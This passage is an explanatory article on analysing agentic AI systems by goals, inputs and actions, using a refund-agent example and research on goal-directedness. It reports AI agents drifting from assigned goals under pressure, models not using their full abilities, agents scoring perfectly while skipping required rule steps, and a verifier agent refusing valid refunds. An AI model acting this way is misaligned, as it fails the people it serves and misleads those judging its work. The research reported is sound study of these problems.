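# Analysing agentic AI systems by their goals, inputs and controllable actions

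## Describing a system by its goals, inputs and actions

An agentic AI system is one that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing actions that affect something outside itself. Common examples are programs that repair faulty software, rebook flights or answer a shop's customers. A simple way to describe such a system is to list its goals, the inputs it receives while running, and the actions it can take. Everything else it deals with, such as customers and databases, is its environment, which the description doesn't cover in detail. No single standard defines this three-part description. Its best-known form comes from a 1995 textbook, and versions of it now appear in research papers, company definitions and policy documents.

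### How such a system runs

Most current agentic AI systems are built around a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text that takes in text and produces more. A language model cannot look up an order or pay out money by itself. The ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, supplies those abilities by feeding the model its inputs, running its tool calls and storing its memory. A tool is a function, such as a web search or a change to a database, that the model invokes by writing a request in a fixed format.

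*Agents of Discovery* (2025) describes a research system made of several language models with specialised tasks, and its division of labour is typical. The developer writes a "system prompt", a standing instruction that sets out the overall scenario, and a user submits the particular task. The models then work without consulting the user, and each tool returns its result to the model that called it.

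For example, a shop might instruct a refund agent to settle complaints under the shop's written rules. The agent reads customers' messages and sometimes order records. It can reply, refund up to €200 or escalate the complaint to a member of staff.

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The scaffold adds the message to the instructions and passes the whole text to the model, which produces more text. If that text is a reply, the scaffold sends it to the customer. If it is a correctly formatted refund request, the scaffold makes the payment and adds the result to the record. The model then receives the longer record and produces more text. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a test of agents in large collections of tools, describes the same cycle as observing, reasoning and acting, where an observation may be a user's message or a tool's output. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes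 the arrangement as "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM means large language model.

### From PAGE to PEAS

The three-part description is based on a scheme much older than these systems. In *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) defined an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. They argued that before writing an agent's program, a designer needs a good idea of its possible percepts (their word for inputs), its possible actions, its goals or performance measure, and its environment. They called this a PAGE description (Percepts, Actions, Goals, Environment) and wrote one for each of five systems, including a medical diagnosis program and a robot that sorts parts.

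Later editions of the textbook replaced PAGE with PEAS (Performance measure, Environment, Actuators, Sensors). The table below compares the 1995 entries for two systems with those in a later edition of *Intelligent Agents*.

| System | Scheme | Goals / performance measure | Percepts / sensors | Actions / actuators | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-picking robot | PAGE | Place parts in correct bins | Pixels of varying intensity | Pick up parts and sort into bins | Conveyor belt with parts |
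| Part-picking robot | PEAS | Percentage of parts in correct bins | Camera, joint angle sensors | Jointed arm and hand | Conveyor belt with parts; bins |
| Medical diagnosis system | PAGE | Healthy patient, minimize costs | Symptoms, findings, patient's answers | Questions, tests, treatments | Patient, hospital |
| Medical diagnosis system | PEAS | Healthy patient, reduced costs | Keyboard entry of symptoms, findings, patient's answers | Display of questions, tests, diagnoses, treatments, referrals | Patient, hospital, staff |

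The change from "goals" to "performance measure" is clearest in the robot's row. *Abstract agent architectures*, a set of lecture slides (Luz, 2006), places the 1995 table next to one from the 2003 edition, where a percentage had replaced the instruction to place parts in the correct bins. A robot either follows that instruction or fails to, but a percentage lets an observer rank two robots that both drop a few parts.

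The new heading also makes clear that the performance measure belongs to an outside observer, who judges how well the system does. Russell and Norvig already held this view in 1995. They warned in a footnote to that year's chapter that the goals in the table need not exist inside the agent, since they only describe the measure for judging its design. They also rejected asking agents to grade themselves, because some could not answer and others would delude themselves. Their doctrine therefore changed little, and the table's medical row stayed almost the same.

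The change did make the vocabulary clearer. With a separate name for the outside standard, "goal" can refer to something inside the system. The later edition lists goal-based agents as one of several kinds of agent program, and Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides adapted from the book, shows the goals of such an agent as a box within it. Whether a system pursues the goal that someone assigns to it then becomes a separate and difficult question.

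An outside measure can still be a bad one. If designers score a vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it picks up, the highest score may go to a machine that empties its bag onto the floor and picks the dirt up again. The later edition therefore advises designers to measure what they want in the environment, here a clean floor, rather than how they think the agent should behave.

The other two substitutions, sensors for percepts and actuators for actions, change the description from what the system perceives and does to the equipment it uses. A jointed arm can do much more than sort parts, so a list of actuators allows for behaviour that a list of actions would exclude. For software, the older wording is often more useful. Knowing that the refund agent can pay out €200 is far more informative than knowing that its "actuator" is a network connection.

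### The clock and the calculator

This definition is broad enough to cover almost anything, and Russell and Norvig accepted that. They meant the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization" that would divide the world into agents and non-agents. Their example was a clock, which can be seen as an inanimate object or as a very simple agent. As an agent, its input history is empty, because nothing that happens outside it should affect its hands. Most clocks always do the right thing by moving their hands properly. If the owner flies from California to Australia, the clock should turn itself back six hours, but it doesn't. Russell and Norvig still consider it rational, because it has no means of perceiving the journey.

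The later edition uses a pocket calculator instead. One could view it as an agent that chooses to display "4" after receiving "2 + 2 =", but the textbook says this analysis would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. That remark makes explicit what the clock example only implies, that the description is worth using where it helps. It helps little with a calculator, whose workings are easy to state directly, but more with a refund agent, because a shop manager who doesn't know how the language model produces its text can still list the system's inputs and the actions it can take.

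Companies' own systems are also hard to divide sharply into agents and non-agents. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) reports a comparison of ten commercial and open-source platforms at a global bank. It distinguishes agentic workflows, in which designers fix the order of steps and the model carries out some of them, from agentic systems, in which the model decides the order. Most of the deployments observed were workflows with some agentic steps. An analyst can list the goals, inputs and actions of such deployments without first deciding whether they are agents.

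### The agent function

The link between inputs and actions has a compact mathematical form. Let P be the set of possible percepts, P* the set of all finite sequences of percepts, and A the set of possible actions. The agent function is then

f: P* → A

In words, f assigns an action to every history of inputs that the system could have received. The textbook illustrates it with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The machine perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, which makes four possible percepts. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. One possible agent function has it suck whenever the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. Writing this function out as a table takes one row per history:

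number of rows = |P| + |P|² + … + |P|ⁿ

where |P| is the number of percepts and n the number of steps. With four percepts the table has 84 rows after three steps and about 1.4 million after ten. For an agent that only plays chess, Russell and Norvig put the size at about 35¹⁰⁰ entries.

No one builds systems out of such tables, so the later edition separates the agent function, an abstract description of behaviour seen from outside, from the agent program, the code that produces the behaviour. A three-line program reproduces the whole vacuum table because the right action there depends only on the latest percept. The function takes the entire percept history as input, while the program receives only the newest percept and must store in memory whatever else it will need.

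In principle, an investigator could discover a system's agent function without examining its internals, by trying every input history and recording the response. If the system chooses partly at random, as language models usually do, the investigator would have to try each history many times and record how often each action follows. This is not feasible for the refund agent because customers can write anything, so testers observe a small sample of the function and infer the rest.

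The function also gives a way to state what a system ought to do. Russell and Norvig's ideal rational agent takes, after each history h, the action with the best expected result:

best action after h = the a in A that maximises E[performance | h, a, K]

Here E is the expected value and K is the knowledge that the designers built in. The formula also contains the inputs, actions and performance measure, so a system's description already includes most of what one needs to judge its conduct. It lacks only K, which has no column in either PAGE or PEAS.

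Under this standard, an agent deserves no blame for ignoring what it could not perceive or for omitting an action it could not take. A pedestrian who crosses an empty street and is killed by a cargo door falling from an airliner has not acted irrationally. Crossing a busy road without looking is irrational, even if no truck has come into view yet, because the pedestrian could have looked and doing so would have improved the expected result. Similarly, a refund agent that pays a false claim has a good excuse if it had no way to get the order record, but a much weaker one if it could have checked the record first.

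### The partially observable decision process

The agent function covers only the system's side of the exchange. Researchers who train and test language-model agents usually add the environment's side with a model called a partially observable Markov decision process. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) is a survey that defines an agent's environment in this way, as a list of seven items ⟨S, A, T, R, Ω, O, γ⟩ (with T here for the transition rule):

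- S is the set of states the environment can be in, including facts hidden from the system.
- A is the set of actions available to the system.
- T gives the probability T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) that the environment moves to state sₜ₊₁ when the system takes action aₜ in state sₜ.
- R assigns a number, the reward, to an action taken in a state.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, that is, inputs.
- O gives the probability of each observation in a given state.
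- γ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the system receives observations and never the state itself. For the refund agent, whether the kettle arrived broken is part of the state. The customer's message is an observation, and an honest customer and a dishonest one can send the same message.

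On the system's side, the rule for choosing actions is the policy, written π. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026), which credits the framework to Kaelbling and colleagues' work of 1998, writes the history at step t as

hₜ = (g, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

and the next action as a draw from the policy, aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ). This is the agent function with some alterations. The policy returns probabilities instead of one fixed action. The history includes the system's own past actions, which would be redundant for a deterministic system, since anyone could recompute them from the inputs, but which carry real information once chance plays a part.

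The most important addition is the goal, g, a piece of text at the start of the history. A language-model agent therefore receives its assigned goal in much the same way as it receives a customer's message, as text to process. The reward is part of the environment, and a trainer or tester computes it from the completed run. This formalism separates the instruction the system receives from the standard others apply to it, whereas PAGE used the single word "goals" for both.

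*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) splits a system's policy into a part that comes from the language model and a part that comes from the scaffold, which controls prompts, tool-call routing and memory. Replacing the scaffold can change the policy even when the model stays the same.

The symbols can be applied to *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark, or standard test, in which an agent much like the refund agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline under written rules. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes the benchmark's decision process. The hidden state consists of the database and the customer's identity, preferences and progress through the conversation. An action is either a tool call that queries or changes the database or a message to the customer. Tool calls have predictable effects, but messages don't,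 because a simulated customer writes the next reply and may reveal the request gradually.

This kind of description also helps to locate faults. The same study classes wrong tool arguments as faults in the actions, breaches of the written rules as faults in the transitions, and customer messages invented by the system as faults in the observations.

### Which parts current definitions mention

Recent definitions of AI agents mention objectives and outputs more often than inputs. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper from February 2026, compared existing definitions with the elements of the OECD's own definition of an AI system. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press report on the paper, all 18 sources reviewed cited objectives and outputs, but only 4 cited data and input. Autonomy was also prevalent, and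 influence on the environment and adaptiveness came up often, though not in every source.

PPC Land takes the low figure as a sign that writers assume data handling and so don't define it. This seems right, because the OECD's definition of an AI system says that it infers its outputs "from the input it receives", so anyone who defines an agent as a kind of AI system has already included inputs. The count must also depend on what qualifies as a mention. In *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD's own summary of the paper, AI agents "perceive and act on their environment", which is hardly possible without input. Four out of eighteen is therefore decent evidence of what people write down, but it doesn't tell us much about what matters in a working system.

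Definitions from practice also give inputs little attention. Willison's one-line definition names the goal and the tools, but only the word "loop" implies that results are returned. The bank in the study by Ali and colleagues defines agentic AI as systems that achieve goals for a user or another system by autonomously forming and carrying out a sequence of actions that call on other systems and change their state. This definition doesn't mention inputs. Omitting them would be a serious problem for a refund agent, because access to order records largely determines whether it can tell a true complaint from an invented one.

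Definitions of agentic AI often mention autonomy, but the three-part description of goals, inputs and actions has no separate entry for it. The actions entry covers some of it. For example, a €200 limit on refunds specifies how much the system can refund before a person has to take over.

Terms also vary. The OECD reserves "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents that divide up complex objectives and work on them over extended periods, and uses "AI agent" for a single unit. The bank's definition makes no such distinction, and the broad sense of "agentic AI system" covers both. Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks with six developers' architectures and found more serious problems than loose terms. Jego argues that legal definitions confuse what a model can do with how the system around it is built, and that they describe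 the statistical prediction of text as if it were deliberation. A list of goals, inputs and actions avoids the second error fairly easily, because one can complete it without making any claim about whether the system thinks.

### The refund agent in three parts

The refund agent's description fits in a few lines. The right-hand column gives the matching item in the decision process.

| Part | Refund agent | In the decision process |
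|---|---|---|
| Goal (assigned by the shop) | Settle complaints under the shop's written rules | g, the text at the head of the history |
| Inputs | Customers' messages; sometimes order records | Observations oₜ |
| Actions | Reply; refund up to €200; escalate | Actions aₜ, drawn from A |
| Environment | Customers, their orders and payments, the shop's staff | State sₜ, partly hidden |

The table has no entry for the reward R because the shop has told the agent what to do but hasn't decided how to measure whether it does it well. *τ-bench* provides one way to measure this. According to *Counsel* (2026), a study of how to evaluate such evaluations, the benchmark compares the database at the end of the conversation with a known correct state and checks whether the agent passed on required information, such as a price. Its retail test set contains 115 such tasks. The method works because the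 test's designers wrote each customer's instructions so that the rules permit only one outcome, which may not be true of real complaints.

Even under those conditions, an agent can get a perfect score despite breaking a rule. The benchmark's designers note that an agent might process a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the rules require, and still leave the database exactly as it should be. The refund agent's goal likewise specifies both a result ("settle complaints") and a restriction on how to reach it ("under the shop's written rules"). A €60 refund to the right customer leaves the same entry in the accounts whether or not the agent followed the rules.

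## Goals: what the system is for and what it pursues

The refund agent's stated goal, "settle complaints under the shop's written rules", is an instruction from the shop. People also use "goal" to mean the standard the shop uses to judge results, the signal that shaped the language model in training, or the aim that best explains the agent's behaviour. These four mostly agree in a well-built system, but they aren't guaranteed to.

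### Four things called "the goal"

The table gives one way in which all four could differ for the refund agent.

| Meaning of "goal" | Where it comes from | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measure | The shop's managers | Share of complaints closed within a day |
| Instruction | The shop, in the system prompt | Settle complaints under the written rules |
| Training signal | The language model's developer | Ratings of how helpful its replies are |
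| Pursued goal | An observer infers it from behaviour | Avoid arguments with customers |

Suppose a customer demands €150 for a coffee machine that broke after the return period ended. Under its instruction, the agent should refuse. It scores best on the performance measure by closing the case as fast as possible, which probably means paying. The training signal was based on which replies people found helpful, and those people never saw this shop's rules. If the agent has so far paid every customer who asked twice, the goal "avoid arguments with customers" explains its behaviour better than the instruction does.

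The instruction is the easiest of these to establish because someone wrote it down. A performance measure may also be written down, but it is easy to choose a bad one, such as scoring the vacuum cleaner by the dirt it picks up. Russell and Norvig also warned that measuring only the first hour of a shift rewards agents that start fast and then do little. Similarly, a shop that scores its refund agent when each conversation closes will miss the refunds that its accountants have to reverse a month later.

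Developers applied the training signal before the shop installed the agent. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that outputs with high scores become more likely. The refund agent receives no score when it settles a complaint, but earlier training can still affect how it does so. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that developers often train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and may also have trained them to keep outputs short and finish promptly. A habit of finishing promptly could easily conflict with an instruction to check every claim against the order record.

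The pursued goal is the hardest to establish, partly because a system can serve a goal that isn't represented inside it, as Russell and Norvig pointed out. A refund agent made of fixed if-then rules could settle every complaint correctly without containing the instruction "settle complaints". A language-model agent has that instruction at the start of its history but may not follow it.

### The intentional stance

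The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed an influential way to attribute goals to a system without examining its internal workings. His "intentional stance" treats the system as a rational agent with goals and beliefs and predicts that it will do what such an agent would do. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), Dennett holds that people are justified in ascribing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. For example, a shop manager can't calculate what a language model will write, but can often guess how something that aims to follow the rules would handle a new kind of complaint.

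A common objection is that this makes goals too cheap. For any policy π that always picks one action, an observer can define a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or choice, as follows:

U(history, action) = 1 if the action is the one π picks, and 0 otherwise

The system maximises U whatever it does. By this standard, a stone has the goal of lying still, and the refund agent has the goal of sending exactly the messages it sends.

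A defender of Dennett can reply that such a goal is useless for prediction, because one must already know the behaviour to specify the goal. This reply is good but leaves open how much a goal must predict, and compared with what. Familiarity also matters, because people usually take the intentional stance towards humans and animals, whose likely goals they know from long experience. They have much less idea which goals to try with a language model.

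### The causal test

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, proposed a stricter criterion, by which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

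Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse's chances of getting it are therefore

choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

choosing left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If an experimenter changes the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1, the two results swap. A mouse passes the test if it learns this over repeated trials and starts choosing left, but a mouse that keeps going right out of habit fails, even though both mice behaved identically before the change.

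The method also distinguishes ends from means. The mouse adapts to changes in the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of position, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt, which shows that position was only a means.

A thermostat fails the test. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. However, designers who knew about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They take the same view of most systems that learn by trial and error. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished policy generally does not, because its weights no longer change.

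The refund agent's weights don't change while it serves customers either, but it can learn of changes from its inputs. Suppose the shop alters the refund tool to issue store credit, while the written rules still specify cash. If nothing in the agent's inputs mentions the change, it will carry on as before, and this proves little, because the test requires that the system can learn of the change. Now suppose the tool's description mentions store credit. If the agent begins to escalate these complaints to staff, it has adapted to the change in what its action does, which is evidence that it had been using the tool to get customers their cash. If it keeps issuing credit, "settle complaints under the written rules" is a poor explanation of its behaviour.

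Whether escalating counts as a change of policy depends on what "policy" means. If it means the function from histories to actions, the policy stays the same and only the history changes. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on the causal definition and count such adjustments as adaptation. They require a system to generate actions towards an objective, to represent how actions relate to outcomes, and to adapt when that relation changes. Their scheme excludes thermostats and gives language models a modest place on a scale with humans at the top, since a model adapts to its context without altering its weights. This definition fits the refund agent better, but it makes agency a matter of degree.

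The causal test can also reveal aims that designers didn't intend. One earlier proposal rewarded content recommenders for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, to stop the recommenders from shifting users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly build such a model from past users' data. A change in how people react to recommendations would then alter the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommender's policy. By the causal test, the recommender could still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, although the original diagram of the system showed no incentive to do so.

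To run the test, someone must be able to change how the environment works. The proof that the method finds the right agents also assumes that each agent responds optimally to every change. Language-model agents often make mistakes, so one that fails to adapt may have misunderstood the tool's description.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott and colleagues return to Dennett's idea and turn it into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision, the formula is

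MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(action | inputs) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of possible actions, E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and π_β is the prediction, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The parameter β represents competence. When β is zero, the predicted choices are random, and as β grows, they approach the best ones. Taking the maximum over β selects the level of competence that best fits the behaviour. "Maximum entropy" means that, for each level of success, the prediction is the most random policy that achieves it, so the only assumptions about the system are its goal and its competence.

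In their worked example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting β is log 2, which predicts the 80% rate exactly. The average log probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero.

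The same arithmetic applies to a refund agent that can only pay or refuse. Suppose 80% of complaints are valid and the agent pays out on every complaint, so it decides correctly 80% of the time. It scores 0.19 for the goal "decide correctly" and 0.69, the maximum, for the goal "pay the customer". By this measure, "pay the customer" therefore explains the agent's behaviour better, even though the agent is right in most cases.

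That comparison also shows a weakness, because payment follows almost directly from the agent's own action. If the choice of utility function is flexible enough, every deterministic policy gets the top score with respect to its own actions, which again raises the objection that goals are too easy to attribute. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the analyst choose target variables that exclude the actions. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little. However, if the analyst omits the variable that the system pursues, the score will be misleadingly low.

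MEG is best read as a measure of evidence that a system pursues a goal. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world and scored an optimal policy for each size. The score for reaching the target fell as the target grew, because more policies would have reached it by accident. MEG does not distinguish seeking a target from avoiding it, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69.

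### Why behaviour doesn't settle the goal

Both the causal test and MEG work best when an analyst already has a candidate goal to test. Inferring a goal from behaviour alone is called inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell studied in a 2000 paper. The basic difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. More importantly, two reward functions that differ only in situations the observer never saw will fit the observed behaviour equally well.

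Armstrong and Mindermann raised the further problem that behaviour depends on both a system's goal and its method of pursuing it, while an observer sees only the behaviour. For example, a system that perfectly maximises a reward R acts exactly like one that perfectly minimises −R. They argued that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because some wrong combinations of goal and method are about as simple as the right one. People usually get around the problem by assuming that others are fairly competent, but they can't infer this from the behaviour alone.

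The refund agent's goal might be to follow the written rules or to leave the customer content. Both goals lead to a refund when a customer reports a broken kettle within the return period, so the shop cannot tell them apart however many such complaints it checks. It needs a case where the two goals lead to different actions, such as a late claim for a coffee machine, where the rules require a refusal but the customer wants the money.

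In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The agent moved through a grid one square at a time towards a goal square. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent had to collect a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. This fits both the goal "reach the square", with the key as a means, and the goal "collect the key and reach the square".

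The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another version, two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither simple goal explains all of these results. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the instruction competes with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games.

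Better experiments can narrow down the candidate goals. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that an observer can in principle identify an agent's goal by designing environments for it. The method only works if the agent sees everything relevant, always acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. Arghal and colleagues consider these conditions unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

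The researchers therefore also looked inside the model using probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The best probe identified the contents of about 70% of the grid's squares. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the grid the probe recovered. Much of what looked like weak pursuit of the goal may therefore have been competent pursuit based on a wrong map. The evidence is indirect, because the agent's moves changed only when the researchers altered the activity in all of the network's layers at once.

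### Ability and effort

A refund agent that pays a false claim may have been unable to detect it, or it may have had the ability and not used it. Everitt and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

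For example, suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high, the model's abilities would allow 19 cm, and the model builds one 18 cm high. It has gained 3 of the possible 4 cm, so its score is 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

The experiments used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors of about 10%. It could measure as often as it liked, so a careful model would repeat its measurements and average them. To estimate what each model could do at full ability, Everitt and colleagues tested it on the separate parts of the task, such as finding the height of one block. They then simulated how well it would do if it performed each part as well in the full task as it had separately. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind,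 OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

Most models did not use their full abilities. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below its estimated potential.

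Longer inputs alone don't explain the shortfall, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the parts one at a time in a single conversation than they did on the combined task. Models ranked fairly similarly across tasks, which suggests a stable trait, though all the tasks involved blocks. The formula measures only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so a low score may reflect a competing goal from training, such as finishing quickly, rather than a lack of goals. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

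### Goal drift

An agent may also start out pursuing its assigned goal and gradually move away from it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this "goal drift" in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. During the simulation, the agent received news articles and emails from colleagues and investors favouring the other goal, but none ordered it to change course. The researchers tested four models, with 20 runs per setting.

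The main drift score is the fraction of the budget invested in stocks suited to the assigned goal without this pressure, minus the fraction with it. If the fraction is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. When the prompt stated the goal plainly, agents told to maximise profits drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. A more forceful prompt, which described the assigned goal as the agent's "one and only goal", significantly reduced drift in every model.

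In a harder test, agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's new investments never drifted in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it failed to sell some of its old shares. Across the models, drift through such inaction was larger than drift through new purchases.

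Arike and colleagues suspected the agents were copying patterns from their own history. When they replaced the profit phase with a long stretch of one repeated token (a word or piece of a word), drift fell sharply in most cases, so distance from the instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of them. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

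If the suspicion is right, the agents' successes are also weaker evidence that they pursue goals. An agent that buys profitable shares for 30 steps may be pursuing profit or repeating what it did before. Only a task that requires the agent to change course can distinguish the two explanations.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the original pressure, all of them held to the profit goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. When models had to switch goals after such a handover, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered in the longest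 test. Most of the others recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the shares they had inherited.

What such an agent pursues depends on both its instruction and the earlier actions in its history, even those taken by another system. For example, if a shop uses a cheap model to open each conversation and a better one to finish it, overly generous offers from the cheap model could affect what the better one pursues.

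Menon and colleagues also tested what happens when the system prompt sets one goal and the next user message tells the model to pursue another. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user, who in the refund agent's case is the customer who wants the money. However, following the system prompt didn't reliably predict resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B did comparatively well on this test but still adopted the weaker model's drift.

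In a second setting, a hospital emergency room, the agents had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths put pressure on them to put the sickest first. Most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Drift is not always bad conduct, because the score counts any departure from the assigned goal, and here drifting would have meant treating the sickest patients first. Both settings offered only two opposed goals, with a fairly clear right answer at each step, so they are much simpler than most real work.

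*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "goal drift" more broadly, for any case in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal. It gives the example of a verifier (an agent that checks the work of others) that rejects results that already meet the task's goal. If the shop added a second agent to approve refunds, and that agent accepted only claims beyond all doubt, it would refuse refunds to customers whose kettles really had arrived broken.

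## Inputs: what the system can perceive

The refund agent's description lists two inputs, customers' messages and sometimes order records. A working agent of this kind receives much more, because everything the scaffold adds to the text the model reads is an input, including notes on past complaints and the results of the agent's own actions. Who can write to each channel also matters, because a customer who wants a refund has less reason to be accurate than the shop's accountant.

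### Channels and their authors

| Channel | In the refund agent | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | System prompt with the written rules | The shop; sometimes the model's developer |
| User messages | Complaints | Customers, or anyone using their accounts |
| Retrieved documents | Returns policy, product manuals, reviews | Shop staff, manufacturers, sometimes the public |
| Tool results | Order records, past tickets, payment confirmations | Whoever runs the tool, and anyone whose text it stores |
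| Stored memory | Notes on earlier complaints | The agent and its scaffold; indirectly, earlier customers |
| Messages from other agents | A fraud checker's verdict | The other agent; indirectly, anyone who writes to it |

Even the input in the first row can have several authors. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives every message a role that identifies its source. System messages come from OpenAI, and developer messages come from the business that builds the application, so the shop's instructions would be a developer message. OpenAI may add system messages without the developer knowing, so a shop that builds on these models may not know every instruction its agent receives.

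Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a similar document for the Claude models, assigns roles by position in the conversation. When one instance of Claude directs others, they should treat its messages as instructions, but it should treat their replies only as information. If the refund agent consulted a fraud checker built this way, the agent would weigh the reply "approve this claim" as evidence but wouldn't have to obey it.

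Text may also come from someone other than the owner of the channel that delivers it. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer comments on a support ticket that an employee promised a full refund. The agent reads the comment through the company's ticket system, so an analyst who listed this input only as "ticket system" would make the customer's claim look like the company's own record.

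Stored memory can carry mistakes from one conversation into the next. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of how memories mislead agents, describes an agent that remembers giving full refunds for lost packages and then offers the same refunds to customers who signed for their goods. The memories may all be accurate, but the agent has drawn the wrong rule from them.

Some input channels are easy to forget, such as tool names and descriptions. *SPA* (2026), a security design for agents, points out that these usually enter the model's text too, so a tool's supplier can influence an agent that never uses the tool. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026), which covers agents that run continuously on people's devices, counts as input everything the software can show the model, including configuration files, the clipboard and contact entries. A refund agent needs a shorter list, but it should also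 cover everything the software can show the model.

### Four states of a fact

Even a complete list of channels shows only what could reach the agent. Suppose the customer with the broken kettle already received a refund for it in March. The table distinguishes four things that might be true of this fact and gives the evidence that would establish each.

| State of the fact | In the example | Evidence |
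|---|---|---|
| It exists | The shop refunded the kettle in March | The shop's accounts |
| The system could obtain it | The agent has a tool that searches past payments | The tool's permissions and a trial search |
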